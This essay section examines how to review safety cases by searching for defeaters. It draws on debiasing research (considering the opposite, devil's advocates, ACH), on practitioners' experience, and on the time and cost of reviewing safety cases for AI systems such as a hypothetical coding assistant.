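In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), researchers asked lawyers how likely they were to achieve their goals in a case, and had some of them think of reasons they might fail. Those lawyers' predictions were no better calibrated than the other lawyers'. Like the developers of a safety case, the lawyers were professionals judging their own work, so this result is a reason to have somebody else look for defeaters too.

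Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard, and afterwards showed more hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. They presumably took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. An assessor who has to find ten defeaters and gets stuck at six might conclude that the case is sound. Giving assessors a list of the case's parts to examine would be safer than giving them a quota of defeaters.

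### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 people in total, that compared considering the opposite with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People evaluated new evidence on a social issue in one experiment and tested an impression of someone's personality in the other. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction did in both experiments.

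The first experiment is fairly close to what an assessor does when reading a developer's evidence. Researchers in this area have asked people whether they would have rated a study's quality the same way if its conclusion had been the opposite. An assessor of the coding assistant could imagine that it had destroyed data in three of the trial's 5,000 tasks. If the developer could then have dismissed the trial because the copied systems were too unlike the live ones, the same objection applies to the clean result.

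Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated a 1979 experiment that had demonstrated the bias, but did not test the remedy. In the original, 48 students read one study suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the first study 3.1 points higher for quality, while opponents rated the second 1.8 points higher. Guess and Coppock found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points among 118 people.

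The 1979 researchers also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. Guess and Coppock dispute this. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. So an assessor who expects the assistant to be safe will probably judge a favourable trial too kindly, but strong evidence of a leak could still change their mind.

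Having to explain a judgement can also help. The debiasing review describes an experiment in which groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining how they had decided considered more of the candidates' attributes, and did so more consistently. This indirectly supports requiring a sentencing statement, as long as assessors know from the start they will have to write one.

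### Does the critic have to mean it?

A company can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who has to argue against the group whatever they think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether this works as well as sincere disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant had to decide on compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but had all been written in advance by the experimenters. The dissenter's arguments were the same for everyone, but some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

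*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) cites an earlier study which suggested that a devil's advocate mainly leads people to think of more support for their original view. Nemeth and her colleagues then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate agreed with the assigned position and that the second disagreed with it, but did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter was more effective than any of the three, judged by the quantity and quality of the group's solutions.

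Appointed critics can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer to finish but produced better assumptions than groups that debated opposing plans, a method called dialectic inquiry.

Most assessors are appointed critics, but Nemeth's findings do not necessarily count against the whole practice. Her experiments measured how a dissenter affects other people's thinking, whereas in a safety-case review someone also investigates the objection. A test with fake passwords will reveal a leak whether or not the person who suggested it expected one. Sincerity probably matters more in meetings, where people can dismiss an objection without testing it. A company that wants a colleague to argue that the coding assistant is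 unsafe should therefore look first for someone who already has doubts, such as the network engineer.

### A plausible method that disappointed

Intelligence agencies recommend a technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to reduce confirmation bias. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, then judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Like a search for defeaters, it is meant to stop professionals from settling on the answer they expected.

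In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this method (ACH) or not on a task for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts who had learned ACH didn't follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They were also less likely to use relevant information about how common each possibility was to begin with. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), reported that analysts who used ACH gave less coherent probabilities and were marginally less accurate.

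Whitesmith also found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) is harder to interpret, because people showed no bias towards guilt with or without ACH, and those who were supposed to use it did not apply it properly.

The table itself may be a weakness. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that going through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing that some items depend on each other. An assessor who resolves defeaters one at a time could likewise miss a cause that several of them share.

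The ACH results don't show that looking for defeaters fails, because the analysts had to assign probabilities to explanations they had been given, not search for a missing hazard. But ACH also seemed sensible, and agencies taught it before anyone had tested it rigorously, so advocates of Assurance 2.0 should not assume that their method will do better.

### Evidence from real safety cases

In interviews by Diemert and colleagues, one engineer said their team had already written a safety case for each release of its product when it started to look for doubts systematically. The team then found about 25 problems it had never noticed. It could fix some immediately, but about 12 were not easy to fix.

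This is good evidence that the earlier safety cases had missed things, but weaker evidence for the value of looking for defeaters, since any fresh reading might have found some of the same problems. The engineer also didn't say how many of the 25 were dangers in the product and how many were flaws in the argument.

Of the 19 people interviewed, 17 said that assessing confidence in a case had helped their past projects. Three had also worked on projects where it had a negative effect. These answers cover every method the interviewees used, including ordinary peer review, which all 19 had used. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts, so people who found such work useless may be missing. Only six interviewees described using the results to support a decision to deploy a system, so even a review that finds real problems may have little influence on whether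 a system is deployed.

Simon Diemert and Jeffrey Joyce have also written about their experience with eliminative argumentation. Such accounts can show that a method is workable on a real project, but not how the project would have gone without it.

None of this work is a controlled experiment on reviewing safety cases. Real cases are hard to study because companies usually keep them confidential, but researchers could write realistic ones and plant flaws in them. They could then randomly assign assessors either to check each step or to look for defeaters, and count the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent. If each assessor reviewed a case with one planted flaw, and 40% found it by checking each step while 60% found it by looking for defeaters, the researchers would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer people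 if each case contained several flaws.

None of these studies links looking for defeaters to fewer accidents either, and such a link would be much harder to establish. If a type of system has one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and better review halves the rate, researchers would need about 47,000 years of combined operation under each kind of review to have the same chance of detecting the improvement. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little evidence even for the benefits of safety cases in general. The case for looking for defeaters therefore rests on the psychology, on engineers' experience, and on examples in which reviewers found real flaws.

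### Trivial doubts and easy defeaters

Assurance 2.0 lets even an unsupported doubt delay a case, so reviewers could obstruct a project by repeatedly raising trivial doubts. *Defeater Cards* proposes to prevent such "frivolous challenges" by requiring a clear rationale for each defeater, preferably one that refers to scientific evidence or an established standard. It also asks reviewers to state where the defeater applies, so that others can check whether it is true.

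If a company applied these requirements from the start, however, it would lose useful hunches, because an engineer who first suspects something is missing has no evidence yet. The company could let anyone raise a vague doubt and give reviewers a few days to make it specific. If they can't, someone outside the development team could decide whether to close it.

Trivial doubts probably do little to improve the assessor's judgement. The debiasing review describes an experiment in which people misjudged whether a personality trait predicted success as a firefighter. Explaining an alternative possibility made their judgements more accurate, but a follow-up suggested that this works only when the alternative is believable. So considering whether a meteorite might destroy the backups is unlikely to make an assessor less biased about the trial.

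Developers can also exploit the method by listing defeaters they know they can refute. Some of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees worried that leaving even resolved defeaters in a case would invite undue criticism from people unfamiliar with the method, and a developer who shares that worry may record only harmless ones. *Defeater Cards* asks for the severity of each defeater partly to prevent such gaming, but developers may rate the severity themselves.

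A better check is to compare the developer's list with one that the assessor made without seeing it. Suppose the developer lists 20 serious defeaters, the assessor lists 10, and four appear on both lists. The developer found four of the assessor's ten, so the developer's 20 may be roughly 40% of all the serious defeaters, which would make 50 in total. The two lists together contain 26, leaving about 24 that neither side has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. The true number of defeaters is probably higher than this estimate, because both lists will tend to include the obvious ones.

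This comparison also means a developer gains nothing by padding its list of doubts. If the developer adds 30 trivial ones, it will still have found only four of the assessor's ten serious doubts.

### Is there time for a careful review?

Thorough review takes a lot of work. In Diemert and colleagues' study, 13 of the 19 interviewees named extra effort as a barrier to assessing confidence. The researchers mention an industrial safety case with about 500 elements. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 125 hours, or about three working weeks, to question every element once. Investigating any doubts would take additional time.

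AI companies release models quickly, but the review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months of work over three months. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a review of that length might end just as the next report came out.

Much of that delay is avoidable. DeepMind's six reviewers could in principle have finished in about three weeks if they had worked full-time, and sooner if the developer had supplied the missing documents. Even a few days of reading can be worthwhile, since the reviewers' first lists of doubts already contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail. A company can also start the review during development and leave only the final test results for the end.

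Assessors can reuse some work from one version to the next. If the coding assistant gets a new model but keeps the same account, the evidence that the account can't delete live data still holds. The trial and the review of code changes are harder to reuse, because both depend on how the model behaves. Reuse therefore saves the most time when safety depends on barriers outside the model.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the review might prevent. Suppose a two-week review of the coding assistant costs the company $150,000, including the programmers' lost time, and a leaked password would cost it $5 million. The review pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a leak by at least three percentage points. The developer of a frontier model, by contrast, bears the full cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to spend too little time on review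 unless a regulator or its customers insist on more.

A more pessimistic objection comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argued in January 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. A company that stopped until it could justify great confidence might wait a long time while its competitors carried on. Anthropic's move to Risk Reports in February 2026 fits this prediction, since the company can conclude in them that a risk is worth running.

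If Greenblatt is right, assessors should expect to reject many of the cases they see. Their reviews could still be useful, as METR's challenges to Anthropic were, because assessors can search for defeaters even in a weak case. An assessor with only a week can examine the claims whose failure would do the most harm, list what nobody has checked, and give a verdict of "insufficient" if serious doubts remain. The company may still deploy the model, but it can't claim that the assessor found it safe.
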